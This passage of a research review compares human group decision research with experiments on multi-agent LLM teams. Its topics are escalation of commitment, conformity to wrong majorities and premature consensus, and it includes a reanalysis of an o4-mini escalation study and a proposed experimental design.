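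Curseu, Schruijer and Fodor (2016), in *Decision rules, escalation of commitment and sensitivity to framing in group decision-making*, came closer to comparing groups of equals with groups under a leader. They assigned groups drawn from 233 professionals with project management experience to either a collaborative rule, where members decide together, or a consultative rule, where one person decides after hearing the others. The groups then made six decisions in which they had already invested money or time.

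Collaborative groups escalated more when the earlier investment was money and less when it was time. Neither structure was better overall. The distinction between money and time is hard to apply to agent teams because a long run uses both together, and both appear as numbers in an agent's context, if they appear at all.

The same experiment suggests that loss framing is not the only cause of escalation. Collaborative groups chose more consistently when the researchers described a choice first in terms of gains and then in terms of losses. If framing alone drove escalation, these groups should also have escalated less with money, but they did not.

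### Directive leaders and groupthink

Groupthink, which the psychologist Irving Janis described in 1972, is the best-known theory of how leaders spoil group decisions. Janis studied foreign-policy disasters and argued that members of close-knit groups can value agreement so highly that they stop examining alternatives. He thought this was more likely when a leader pressed for a favourite solution.

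Flowers tested part of Janis's theory in 1977 with student teams working on a crisis problem. She trained some leaders to invite discussion and others to push their own solution. Teams whose leaders invited discussion proposed more solutions and brought out more of the facts that members had been given. But teams of people who knew each other did no worse than teams of strangers, even when the leader pushed a solution. Janis would have expected the poorest decisions from teams that had both familiar members and such a leader.

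In an experiment Leana published in 1985, groups with directive leaders also proposed and discussed fewer alternatives. Contrary to Janis's prediction, members of less cohesive groups kept more of their doubts to themselves, perhaps because people find it easier to disagree with colleagues they trust.

Other tests gave the theory partial support. In *Groupthink* (1984), groups of intermediate cohesion made the best decisions, while highly cohesive groups without adequate decision procedures tended to make the worst. However, the researchers found this pattern only after redefining their categories of cohesion, which makes it weaker evidence than a confirmed prediction. Esser (1998), in *Alive and well after 25 years*, cites a 1990 review in which most studies had confirmed only part of what they tested. Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues (1992) called the evidence mixed at best, and Aldag and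 Fuller (1993), in *Beyond Fiasco*, proposed replacing the theory with a more general model of group decisions.

The effect of a directive leader has held up better than the effect of cohesion, and it has a fairly clear mechanism. When a leader announces a solution early, the group searches less widely, and facts that only one member knows are less likely to come out. In an agent team, that member could be a tester who has seen the failures. But Flowers and Leana measured how widely groups searched before deciding, not whether they dropped a failing plan, so the link from directive leadership to persistence is an inference.

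### Real and assigned disagreement

If initial agreement helps keep a group committed to a failing project, disagreement might help it stop. A common way to add disagreement is to appoint a devil's advocate, a member assigned to argue against the prevailing view. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) compared this contrived dissent with authentic dissent in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*.

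Researchers asked people individually how they would divide money between two alternatives, then used the answers to form three-person groups whose members either shared a preference or differed. They appointed a devil's advocate in some groups of each kind. Over a series of decisions, escalation fell in the groups that had both differing preferences and a devil's advocate.

One possible explanation is that the advocate procedure needs a mixed group, because in a like-minded group nobody believes the advocate's case, including the advocate. A mixed group may in turn need the procedure to keep the minority from giving way before the others have considered its reasons. The experiment does not establish this explanation. Greitemeyer and colleagues also discuss whether the change in behaviour was rational, since less escalation is an improvement only if the group should drop the course of action.

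Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already favour. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) studied this tendency in 201 employees and managers working in groups of three. Its results suggest that genuine disagreement makes the search more balanced, and that an assigned devil's advocate also helps, but less.

Disagreement can help a group even when nobody starts with the right answer. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, asked 135 three-person groups to make a hiring decision. Each member had different facts, and the best candidate became apparent only when members combined them. Groups whose members all favoured the same inferior candidate hardly ever found the best one. Groups that disagreed found the best candidate more often, even when every member had started with a wrong preference.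 This is probably because groups that already agree have little reason to keep exchanging facts.

In a hierarchy, people may disagree without saying so in the discussion. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) assigned 96 people to groups of three seniors and one junior. In one condition, an LLM in the chat raised its own counterarguments every eight turns. In the other, the junior could also privately send the LLM objections, which it reworded and posted as its own.

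The LLM's own counterarguments made the atmosphere more open and the members more satisfied. The private channel increased the juniors' participation but left them feeling less safe and less satisfied. Hiding who had raised an objection did not make the juniors feel safe raising one. The experiment did not measure persistence, but it shows that members can gain little from being allowed to speak if they expect to suffer for it.

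### Causes that agents may not share

Sunk costs are among the better-supported causes of human escalation. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, a 2012 meta-analysis by Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, reviewed more than 160 studies and found strong evidence that people escalate more when they have already spent more money or time. The evidence on responsibility looks less secure now, because the failed and mixed replications of Staw came later. Any tendency of journals to publish positive results could also bias the meta-analysis. The pooled evidence mostly concerns individuals because, as Rice points out, only a small part of the field has studied groups.

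Part of the apparent effect of past spending may come from how close a project is to completion. Rice describes a 2003 conference paper by Nowakowski and colleagues, who argued that groups respond mainly to this closeness. The two are easy to confuse because more money spent usually means less work left. Unlike past spending, closeness to completion can be a good reason to continue.

The evidence that accountability reduces escalation also looks weaker than it once did. An influential 1992 experiment by Simonson and Staw compared ways of reducing escalation, including holding people accountable for how they made decisions as well as for the results. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* records a failed replication that included a second experiment with an even stronger version of the treatment. Little evidence from humans therefore supports telling an agent in its prompt that it will be held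 accountable for its reasoning.

People remember what a manager did and can take persistence as a sign of trustworthiness, which gives the manager a reason to continue a project even when its prospects don't justify it. An LLM agent has no career and usually no reputation that outlasts the task. It can still act as if it had both, as o4-mini did when its prompt described a vice-president whose job and reputation were at risk. An agent's concern for reputation therefore depends partly on the role its designer writes.

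Fear of punishment can make people go along with a group. In Solomon Asch's experiments, people gave the majority's plainly wrong answer on about a third of the critical trials, some while privately disagreeing. Lee and colleagues describe such compliance as a way to avoid trouble with people who have more power. An agent that gives in to its teammates probably does so for other reasons, such as training that rewards agreement or the repetition of one answer in its context. Anonymity is meant to protect people from retaliation, so it may do little for an agent.

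A manager cannot forget having chosen the failing division, but an agent has a record of its earlier choice only if its context includes one. A designer could delete the 8 units of spending from that context and keep the forecast, although the agent would lose any useful information the spending carried. Human groups usually bring in a new decision maker instead, but *Vicarious Entrapment* suggests this may fail if the newcomer feels connected to the previous one.

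Other causes of persistence don't depend on feelings. Voting can amplify an error that many members share, a leader can end the search for alternatives early, and a member may not share a fact that only they know. Similar initial opinions are especially likely to be a problem in LLM teams, because agents built on the same model often start with them. A devil's advocate built on that model may resemble one appointed in a like-minded human group, whereas Greitemeyer and colleagues reported less escalation when the advocate joined a group that already disagreed.

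## Two agents and a losing investment: equals against a superior with an adviser

Only one published experiment appears to test directly whether authority structure changes how often a team of LLM agents escalates its commitment. It is the third study in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, by Emilio Barkett, Olivia Long and Paul Kröger, who also ran the experiments in which o4-mini, deciding alone, moved money out of a failing division. In this study, two o4-mini agents exchanged three rounds of messages about how to divide new money between two divisions of a company. In all 500 runs, whoever made the new decision was also responsible for the earlier investment, which had gone badly.

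In 251 of the runs, the two agents were peers who decided jointly (a flat team). In the other 249, one agent was a vice-president who decided alone, and the other was an assistant who could only advise. Barkett and colleagues classed 249 of the 251 peer decisions (99.2%) as escalation, compared with 115 of the vice-president's 249 (46.2%). They concluded that agents deciding together may amplify one another's bias instead of correcting it.

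### Checking the numbers

A chi-square test compares counts like these with the counts expected if authority structure made no difference. Barkett and colleagues report a value of 174.77. Their counts give that value with a continuity correction, a small adjustment often used for tables with two rows and two columns. Chance cannot plausibly explain a difference this large.

They also give the expected number of escalations as about 68 in each group, but that is the expected number of runs without escalation. The expected number of escalations is about 181 under the vice-president and 183 among the peers. The mistake doesn't affect the test.

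The funding figures are a bigger problem. The paper's table gives the average share of the money that went to one division, Consumer Products, as 0.462 under the vice-president and 0.992 among the peers. These are the two escalation rates written as decimals. Over all 500 runs they would average 0.728, but the text reports an overall average of 0.487. The peers' figure is incompatible with that average, because it would bring the overall average to 0.498 even if the vice-president had given Consumer Products nothing.

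The overall average is probably correct, because it fits the other results. The share has a reported standard deviation of 0.369, and the gap between the two divisions' allocations averages $12.70 million, with a standard deviation of $7.54 million. These three figures and the overall average agree almost exactly if the agents were dividing $20 million, the sum in the single-agent experiment. Each group's own average, the most important figure for comparing the two teams, is missing.

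### What the agents may have done with the money

Barkett and colleagues do not define escalation for this study. The average funding gap was $12.70 million, so the better-funded division received about $16.35 million of the $20 million, and the agents usually concentrated the money in one division. The count of escalations may therefore reflect how often they funded either division heavily, rather than how often they did so for the failing one.

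The study cannot have counted a run as escalation whenever Consumer Products received at least half of the money. Under that definition, the reported gap would put the division's average share at 54% or more, but the reported average is 48.7%.

Other definitions do fit, and they lead to very different conclusions. The two simplified reconstructions in the table below both reproduce the reported counts, the overall average share and its standard deviation, and the average gap.

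| | If the peers compromised | If the peers went all in |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "escalation" | The failing division gets any money | The failing division gets more than half |
| Which division fails | Always Consumer Products | Sometimes one, sometimes the other |
| Vice-president's choices | Everything to the failing division in 115 runs, nothing in 134 | Splits of roughly 63% to 37%, with the failing division ahead in 115 runs |
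| Peers' choices | Splits of roughly 63% to 37% in 249 runs, nothing to the failing division in 2 | Everything to the failing division in 249 runs, nothing in 2 |
| Average to the failing division under the vice-president | $9.2 million | $9.8 million |
| Average to the failing division among the peers | $10.2 million | $19.8 million |

If the peers compromised, both kinds of team put nearly the same amount into the failing division, and the gap between 99.2% and 46.2% comes from how the results were counted. If the peers put all the money into that division, they invested twice as much in it as the vice-president did. Barkett and colleagues also found unequal variances in the allocations, which suggests that the two structures led agents to divide the money differently. But they don't report each group's variance, so it is unclear which group was more extreme.

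The paper's discussion is also mixed. It groups this study with the experiments in which agents rationally withdrew money, but then describes near-universal escalation among the peers.

Agents can concentrate their money even when there is no failing project to defend. In *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, 2026), ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano built stock portfolios over seven rounds of debate. When the sampling temperature (the randomness of a model's output) was low, an initial lean toward US shares became a consensus within one or two rounds, and returns were lower. If the peer agents in Barkett's study behaved similarly, they may have settled on one division because discussion drew them together, regardless of what they had invested before.

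It is still unclear what the 99.2% measured. No code, corrected version or replication that would settle the question appears to be public, and Barkett's website describes the project as past work of a research group he leads at the Columbia AI Alignment Club. Xiao and Yu cite the paper, but they tested agents that search for documents, and Bose tested a single agent.

### Differences other than rank

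Even if escalation did mean putting most of the money back into the failing division, the peers and the vice-president would still differ in several ways that could explain the result.

The peers had equal rights, but they also had to agree, since a majority in a team of two is unanimous. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of equality from the effect of having to reach consensus. The need to agree could make the pair more or less persistent. An agent that wants to withdraw the money may give way to one that wants to reinvest it, or the two may split the difference. Kameda and Sugimori studied human groups of equals and found more entrapment in those that had to agree unanimously.

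Peers who decide jointly also share responsibility for the result, whereas the vice-president bears it alone. Research on people is divided over whether sharing responsibility makes escalation more or less likely, as the earlier disagreement between Whyte and Bazerman showed. In every run of the agent experiment, the decision maker was responsible for the original investment and the results were bad. Without runs that had good results or an inherited investment, it is impossible to tell whether either team was responding to its past choice at all.

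Finally, the prompts had to describe the two arrangements in different words, and the wording itself may have had an effect. "Vice-president" may suggest a decisive executive, and a request for a joint decision may sound like a request to agree. In *The Bias is in the Details* (2025), adding detail to prompts improved models' resistance to one bias by up to 14.9% and worsened their resistance to another by up to 8.8%. Effects that small could not account for a gap of 53 percentage points, but they came from changing the amount of detail, not the model's role. The same o4-mini put 69% of the money into a failing division when its prompt described a vice-president with a personal stake in the division.

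### Why 46.2% does not show that a superior helps

The vice-president escalated less than half as often as the peers, but this does not show that a leader makes agents less biased than they would be alone. The experiment did not include a lone agent facing the same task for the same number of rounds.

The single-agent experiment is the nearest substitute, but its implications depend on the missing definition of escalation. In that experiment, o4-mini gave its failing division an average of $4.65 million of the $20 million and never more than $8 million. If escalation means giving that division more than half, the lone agent escalated in none of its 500 runs, and a rate of 46.2% under a vice-president would be a large increase. If escalation means giving it any money at all, the lone agent must have escalated in at least 58% of runs to average $4.65 million with a maximum of $8 million, and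 the vice-president would have reduced the bias.

The rounds of messages could also have their own effect, though *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) gives one reason to doubt it. The paper tested seven models, varying how much they could reason before answering. On average, all seven leaned away from escalation, the opposite of the human tendency, and more reasoning did not detectably change this. However, an agent in a three-round discussion also rereads positions that it and its partner have already taken. Xiao and Yu's agents were less likely to abandon a false trail when their context contained earlier steps along it, so a record of three rounds might make an agent keep its first answer even if longer private reasoning would not.

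Central control can also cause persistence. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Systems via Pressure Fields and Temporal Decay* (2026), a hierarchical system always directed work to the part of the problem in the worst state. If a proposed change failed to improve that part, it remained the worst and the system selected it again. In 180 of 270 runs, the system made no change in 50 steps, and it rejected 98.7% of all proposals. It scored 1.5%, compared with 48.5% for a design in which agents worked on different parts in parallel. A rigid rule for choosing the next task caused this loop, so a leader that could set a hopeless part aside might have avoided it.

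### An experiment that could settle it

A better experiment would keep the $20 million task but record exactly how much the failing division receives, instead of classifying each run as escalation or not. It would also choose the failing division at random. Reinvestment and concentration would then be easy to tell apart, because a team that tends to favour one division regardless of results would favour the failing one only about half the time.

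Five arrangements would separate most of the possible causes:

| Arrangement | How the allocation is settled |
|---|---|
| One answer | A lone agent decides immediately |
| Three rounds alone | A lone agent reviews its own answer over three rounds, then decides |
| Final word | Two agents exchange three rounds of messages, then one of them decides |
| Random draw | Two agents exchange the same messages, each submits an allocation, and software picks one at random |
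| Agreement | Two agents exchange the same messages and must submit the same allocation |

The random draw gives two agents equal rights without requiring them to agree, which a two-agent vote cannot do. Writing *R* for the average amount that goes to the failing division, the full difference between a pair that must agree and an agent that answers once is then a sum of four steps:

*R*(agreement) − *R*(one answer) = [*R*(three rounds alone) − *R*(one answer)] + [*R*(final word) − *R*(three rounds alone)] + [*R*(random draw) − *R*(final word)] + [*R*(agreement) − *R*(random draw)].

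The four bracketed terms measure the effects of extra rounds, adding an adviser under a superior, equal rights, and having to agree. Xiao and Yu used the same kind of sum to separate the effect of a long history from the effect of the dead-end work in it.

Suppose the averages, in the order of the table, were $5 million, $6 million, $8 million, $8 million and $15 million. Extra rounds would then add $1 million, an adviser under a superior would add $2 million, equality would add nothing, and the need to agree would add $7 million. The superior would invest $8 million, far less than the $15 million from the pair that had to agree, as in the original study, but would still be more biased than a lone agent. A leader reduces the bias only if the second bracket, the effect of adding an adviser under a superior, is negative.

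*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) shows that such controls are practical. It compared ten identical agents debating for three rounds with agents that corrected their own answers in isolation and agents that received reasoning from unrelated problems. For the small models tested, working in isolation gave a better balance of accuracy and cost. Adding messages about unrelated problems to the investment experiment would show whether a partner's arguments matter or whether any extra text has the same effect.

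All the two-agent arrangements should use the same job titles and the same account of who made the first investment, and differ only in the sentence on how the allocation is settled. Agachan and colleagues come close to this with their two managers. Separate runs would then vary whether both agents, one of them, or a predecessor made the first investment. The prompt would also have to specify what happens if the pair cannot agree, because a default of keeping the current funding would favour the failing division.

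Some runs should vary only the earlier spending, to test for a sunk-cost effect. Others should include a losing division that is forecast to recover. Without those runs, a team that abandons everything that has lost money could look unbiased.

If results vary as much as in the original study, where the standard deviation was about $7.4 million, an 80% chance of detecting a $2 million difference would require roughly 215 runs of each arrangement. But repeating one prompt hundreds of times shows only how agents respond to that prompt. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, all seven models leaned the same way on loss aversion, but results differed so much across the five test items that the average could not be distinguished from zero. The runs should therefore cover many company stories, several wordings of each rule, and models besides o4-mini.

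## How agreement among equals can fix an error in place

Whether a flat team drops a failing plan depends on its members' initial opinions and on how they change one another's minds. The planner, coder and tester can vote right away or talk until they agree.

### Voting on first opinions

Write *q* for the chance that a single agent wrongly favours continuing. A majority of three is wrong when exactly two agents are wrong or all three are. If their errors are independent,

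P(team continues) = 3*q*²(1 − *q*) + *q*³.

At *q* = 0.6 this gives 0.648, the roughly 65% used earlier. At *q* = 0.3 it gives 0.216. With five agents, the figures are 0.683 and 0.163.

If the agents always make the same mistakes, three votes carry no more information than one, and the team continues with probability *q*. Copies of one model probably fall between this case and full independence. Suppose three agents share a single judgement in half of cases and judge independently in the rest. At *q* = 0.3, the team continues 25.8% of the time, so it gets only half the benefit of independent votes.

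Some plans can also fool nearly every agent even when the average error rate is low. Suppose every agent judges the same two thirds of failing plans correctly but misjudges the other third 90% of the time. Each agent's overall error rate is still 30%. But a vote of three agents is wrong 97.2% of the time on the difficult third, so the team continues 32.4% of all failing plans, compared with 30% for a single agent. With five agents the figure is 33.0%. A low average error rate is therefore weak evidence that a vote among agents built on the same model is reliable.

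### When every peer disagrees

Discussion lets agents see one another's opinions before they decide. Asch's experiment is the standard test of how this affects people, and *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) describes and adapts it. Asch showed participants a line and asked which of three others had the same length. Seven to nine actors answered aloud before the one real participant, and on certain trials they all named the same wrong line. When one actor gave the right answer instead, participants' conformity rate fell from about 32% to about 5.5%.

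Soffer's team gave 12 open-weight models nine tasks, including exam questions, logic puzzles and a text version of Asch's line-comparison test. For each model, they kept only the questions it had answered correctly alone. They asked each question again in a fresh context that showed seven peers choosing the same wrong option without giving reasons. The six models that solved at least 70% of the questions alone adopted the wrong answer in 10.4% of cases. The average for all 12 was 13.3%, or 6.7% when the prompt asked for reasoning before the answer.

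These rates are well below Asch's 32%, but the comparison is rough. People can see at a glance which lines match, while many of the smaller models found the text version difficult. Five of the 12 models conformed more than 32% of the time on that task, and all five had 8 billion parameters or fewer. Each model also tended to conform more on the tasks it found harder. This is worrying for teams with failing plans, because they are most likely to need a dissenter when the evidence is hard to interpret.

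When one of the seven peers gave the right answer, the models' average conformity was 14.1%, about the same as before. Models with at least 27 billion parameters conformed slightly less, while the two smallest conformed slightly more. Conformity in those two fell sharply only as the right answers approached a majority. For agents like these, a coder who sides with the tester adds one vote but does not make dissent much easier.

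Meaningless labels had a larger effect. When the prompt assigned the agent to "Group Blue", it followed a wrong majority from its own group 16.4% of the time and one from "Group Green" 4.2% of the time. Adding a Green ally that gave the correct answer made the agent follow the wrong Blue majority more often, 22.5% of the time. The pattern was similar when the labels named model families, so a team that mixes models to get independent opinions may do better to hide which model gave each answer.

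### Track records and the size of the majority

Members of a real team also know how often their peers have been right before. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) tests the effect of this knowledge with BenchForm, a benchmark of 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions. A model answered each question alone and then again after six scripted peers had answered. Among the largest models in five families, 23.5% of the answers that had been right became wrong when the peers unanimously gave a wrong answer. The figure was 31.3% when the peers had answered correctly in earlier rounds. With Llama3-70B, it rose from 33.9% after one such round to 44.4% after five. A planner whose early steps went well could likewise be harder to challenge once the plan starts to fail.

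The opposite history, in which the peers had been wrong in earlier rounds and then gave the right answer, led the models to abandon even more of their own right answers (47.2%). Weng and colleagues count this as conformity, though the agent is moving away from its peers. The equivalent in an agent team would be a tester that has raised several false alarms and then reports a real failure. The other agents might distrust the report even if they had privately reached the same conclusion.

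Error rates usually fell when the peers were split. When only three of the six had a bad record and the other three a good one, Llama3-70B's error rate in this second test fell from 69.9% to 32.6%. But with Qwen2-72B, replacing one of six agreeing peers with a dissenter raised the error rate from about 30% to 39.9%. Both models date from 2024, and since they responded differently, one dissenter may not protect a newer model.

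### Harmful and helpful revision

Conformity could be harmless if right answers spread as easily as wrong ones. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, tested whether they do, using 2,500 multiple-choice questions and four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered each question, read the answers of six scripted peers, and answered again.

In the baseline, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. Models then changed 15.6% of their right answers to wrong ones and 32.7% of their wrong answers to right ones. The first rate rose to 62.9% when all six peers agreed on a wrong answer, while the second rose only to 51.5% when all six agreed on the right answer. Giving one peer a title such as "team leader" had a smaller effect than peer agreement.

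Qu and colleagues caution that the peers gave no explanations, which an agent may need in order to solve a question it got wrong, and that the questions needing correction were probably harder. The baseline also favours their conclusion. The right answer already had three votes and no wrong answer had more than one, so moving to six right votes was a smaller change than moving to six wrong ones. The gap between 62.9% and 51.5% is a fairer measure of the asymmetry than the gap between the two increases, and it varies by model. Qwen2.5-7B was almost equally easy to move in either direction, giving up 95.5% of its right answers when the group was wrong and 98.2% of its wrong answers when the group was right.

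In the experiment by Soffer and colleagues, the same model, Qwen2.5-7B, followed a wrong majority at most 16.9% of the time. The questions in the two experiments only partly overlapped, and in the one by Qu's team the model had already given an answer, which it could still see when its peers contradicted it. Being asked again does not by itself explain the gap, because the model changed just 7.4% of its answers when all six peers said they were unsure. Conformity rates evidently depend on the details of the exchange, so a rate from one experiment is a poor guide to how often a given team will yield.

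Wrong peers also made errors more alike. When all six peers shared a wrong answer, 56.8% of initially wrong answers changed to match it. In a team, this would produce a wrong majority from scattered mistakes that a vote might have cancelled out.

### Conformity, persuasion and second thoughts

An agent that changes its answer after a discussion might have changed it anyway. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. Five copies of GPT-4o first answered 4,900 exam questions independently. When they disagreed on a question, each agent answered it again under three separate conditions: with no information about its peers, with its peers' answers, and with its peers' answers and reasoning.

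With no peer information at all, 37% of answers changed. Among the answers that stayed the same in that condition, 29.3% switched to a peer's answer when the agent saw the others' answers without reasons. These 960 switches are the best estimate of conformity in the experiment, and they went in every direction:

- 349 corrected an error;
- 295 introduced one;
- 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

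A further 487 answers stayed the same under both of these conditions and changed to a peer's answer only when the agent could read the peers' reasoning. These changes look more like persuasion, but they were no safer, since 146 corrected an error and 166 introduced one. In a separate test on questions chosen because GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead on them, it switched to a wrong answer 64.4% of the time when one peer stated that answer without reasoning, and 87.0% of the time when given a plausible but false argument for it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-Plus were harder to mislead, but false arguments also swayed them more than bare answers did.

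Whether discussion helps depends partly on whether anyone in the group has the right answer. Hao and colleagues compared agents that had the same number of peers backing their first answer. When at least one peer was right, agents with a wrong answer adopted the right one 33.1% of the time, while agents with a right answer gave it up 24.4% of the time, which suggests that agents are not always easier to mislead than to correct. But of the wrong agents that had kept their answer without peer information, 49.2% had no correct peer. If the planner, coder and tester have all misread the same log, discussion gives them no correct reading to adopt.

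Instructions to think independently don't solve the problem, because they discourage good changes along with bad ones. Qu's team asked models to reconsider their answers after hearing from their peers. With an instruction to think independently, harmful revisions fell from 63.9% to 41.2% when the peers were unanimously wrong, but helpful revisions also fell, from 52.7% to 33.4%, when the peers were unanimously right. Hao's team tried to target the agents most likely to adopt a peer's answer and found no detectable gain in accuracy.

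### Agents that yield but keep their premise

An agent may state the group's answer while its internal state still holds the basis for its own answer. Ni and Zou (2026) tested this in *Silent Dissent* with questions that depend on an unstated intermediate fact. To name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família stands, for example, a model must first work out that the country is Spain. Each agent first answered correctly alone, then three scripted peers all gave a wrong answer that belonged to a different country. Just before the agent answered again, the researchers checked its activations for traces of the original intermediate fact.

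Their main tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words an internal state makes the model likely to produce later. They recorded how often the original intermediate fact ranked among the top 100 tokens and subtracted the same figure for an unrelated fact, so a score of zero means no trace of the original fact above chance.

| Model | Agents that yielded | Score, own earlier answer visible | Yielded with earlier answer hidden | Score, earlier answer hidden |
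|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

The scores cover only agents that yielded. In three of the four models, those agents still represented the original premise clearly. In Llama, this representation was negligible until the researchers hid the agent's earlier answer. With that answer hidden, the model cannot reread it, so any representation of the premise must come from working it out again from the question.

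Agents that yielded represented the fact behind their peers' answer as well as the premise, so representing the premise does not show that they believed it. To test whether the premise could still affect behaviour, Ni and Zou pushed the agents' internal state toward it. This brought back the original answer in up to 41% of attempts with Qwen3.5-4B, compared with 8% for an unrelated fact. The effect was weaker in the larger Qwen model and absent in the other two models. A unanimous "continue" can therefore overstate how far a team's members agree, at least for some models. Counting the hidden opinions instead would not have reliably fixed this, because in free debates they were generally no more accurate than the stated ones.

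Asking agents whether their peers influenced them is also an unreliable check. When Weng's team asked models about cases in which they had conformed, Llama3-70B's answers acknowledged peer influence in 160 of 254 cases, and Qwen2-72B's did so in only 7 of 260.

The effect of hiding a model's earlier answer may be the most useful result for team design. Qwen3.5-4B almost always kept its earlier answer when it could see it and almost always yielded when it could not. A shared record of each member's first verdict could thus help a tester that was right stick to its verdict, but it could equally do the same for a planner that was wrong, as the earlier experiments with dead-end search histories suggest. Llama, however, yielded more when its earlier answer was visible.

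### Larger groups

The majority formula predicts that a larger team will follow its members' initial lean more reliably, but interaction can produce a different result. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied a game in which two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters, and the rules don't require the whole group to agree. The researchers extracted choice probabilities from four models to simulate groups far larger than they could have run directly.

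Single GPT-4o agents had almost no preference between the words in one pair. But among groups that reached agreement, groups of three settled on one particular word 59.9% of the time, groups of 10 did so 72.0% of the time, and groups of 100 did so 98.1% of the time. Groups of 1,000 always settled on that word.

In a small group, a few chance matches can fill everyone's memory with either word. In a large group, chance evens out, and a slight tendency to return to one remembered word more readily than the other decides the outcome. This tendency can reverse the group's starting preference. With another pair of words, single Llama agents favoured one, but groups of six or more came to favour the other.

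The group size at which outcomes became fixed ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words, so there is no general rule for a safe team size. The game is at most an analogy for a failing plan, because it has no right answer and rewards agreement for its own sake. The analogy would be closer for a team whose prompts praise consensus or whose software ends a discussion as soon as everyone agrees.

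*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found that, on tasks with right answers, going from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. Larger groups made fewer reasoning errors but more often suppressed a correct minority answer.

### Agreeing too early

Pitre and colleagues studied when debates go wrong. They ran 7,300 tasks, including medical, financial, ethical and programming problems. A language model labelled the errors in 3,211 debates that lasted more than one round and ended with a wrong answer. It found premature consensus in 59.6% of them. In 62.1%, the agents kept a wrong framing of the problem after someone had offered a correction. Errors were most frequent in the second round, when agents first saw one another's answers.

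These counts do not establish that early agreement caused the failures. An initial comparison found premature consensus in 71% of failed debates and 20% of successful ones, but the labelling prompt for failed debates presupposed a failure, while the prompt for successful ones did not reveal the outcome. When the researchers later had 304 debates labelled without revealing the outcomes, premature consensus appeared in 134, split almost evenly between debates with right and wrong answers. Agreeing quickly is efficient when the answer is right, so the label does not distinguish good teams from bad ones.

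After agents in a failed debate agreed prematurely, they were 2.8 times as likely to ignore a tool's result as agents at the same stage of other failed debates, and 1.6 times as likely to ignore a correction. A difficult question might cause agents both to agree too early and to ignore evidence later, but this sequence would keep a team on a failing plan even after tests showed problems.

The same data also allow a calculation of recovery and breakage, the shares of wrong and right initial majorities that a debate reverses:

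| Questions | Initial majority wrong | Recovery | Breakage | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance (FinQA) | 63% | 20% | 5% | +10.8 |
| Linked facts (HotpotQA) | 59% | 42% | 12% | +20.1 |
| Linked facts (MuSiQue) | 79% | 21% | 8% | +14.5 |
| Exams (MMLU) | 46% | 29% | 3% | +11.8 |
| Medicine (MedQA) | 93% | 61% | 5% | +55.8 |
| Ethics | 30% | 11% | 17% | −9.0 |
| Overall | 61% | 34% | 9% | +17.1 |

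Two thirds of wrong majorities stayed wrong, which supports the worry about lock-in. Even so, the debates improved accuracy on every kind of question except ethics, where an agent has little to check a claim against. The medical figure is hard to interpret because the initial majority was right only 7% of the time, which is worse than guessing and suggests that many first answers were missing or unusable. The study also didn't compare the debates with agents reconsidering alone, so some of the improvement may have come from reconsidering rather than discussion. Access to evidence mattered more than team size. On the two sets of linked-fact questions, letting agents retrieve documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%.

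### Agents and people on the same puzzle

*From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (Tak, Misu and colleagues, 2026) compares LLM groups with 500 human group chats. The humans and LLMs worked on versions of the Wason selection task, in which solvers decide which cards to turn over to test a rule. Each LLM group had three agents built on small open-weight models, and each agent could speak, change its answer or leave.

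The agents followed majorities more than people did, settled earlier, and were less likely to bring up a card that only one member had chosen. Groups did better when members switched to a majority answer that was better than their own, and worse when the majority answer was inferior. In the LLM groups, even one switch to an inferior answer was associated with a final score below the starting average.

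An agent that started with the right answer often failed to persuade the others. In 46% to 51% of such LLM groups, the final average was below the score of the best starting member. Human groups fell short in 53% to 79% of comparable cases, even though people followed majorities less. But a group falls short on this measure whenever any member ends below the best starting answer, so a human group can do badly just because one stubborn member refuses to change.

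Even when all three agents began with the right answer, discussion lowered their average score by 10.5 percentage points. Since no agent began with a wrong answer, pressure from a wrong majority cannot have started the decline. Groups in which no agent began with the right answer improved most when their three wrong answers were different. Using several models helped the average member because it produced more varied first answers. Once Tak and colleagues accounted for that variety, mixing models had no further effect.

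### Voting or talking

Discussion spreads correct information as well as errors. In Hao's experiment, agents answered the disputed questions correctly 45.9% of the time after reading their peers' reasoning and 42.2% after reconsidering alone. But discussion improved the majority vote no more than reconsidering alone did. Across all 4,900 questions, the majority was right 76.2% of the time on first answers and 77.4% after either method. Compared with reconsidering alone, discussion made the majority right on 107 questions and wrong on another 107, while using 57% more tokens.

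Correcting one agent's answer changes the result of a vote only if it tips the majority. If three of five agents already have the right answer, persuading a fourth doesn't change the result. If only two have it and one of them gives in, the wrong majority grows but the result is the same. A flat team that will vote therefore gains less from discussion than its members' individual scores suggest.

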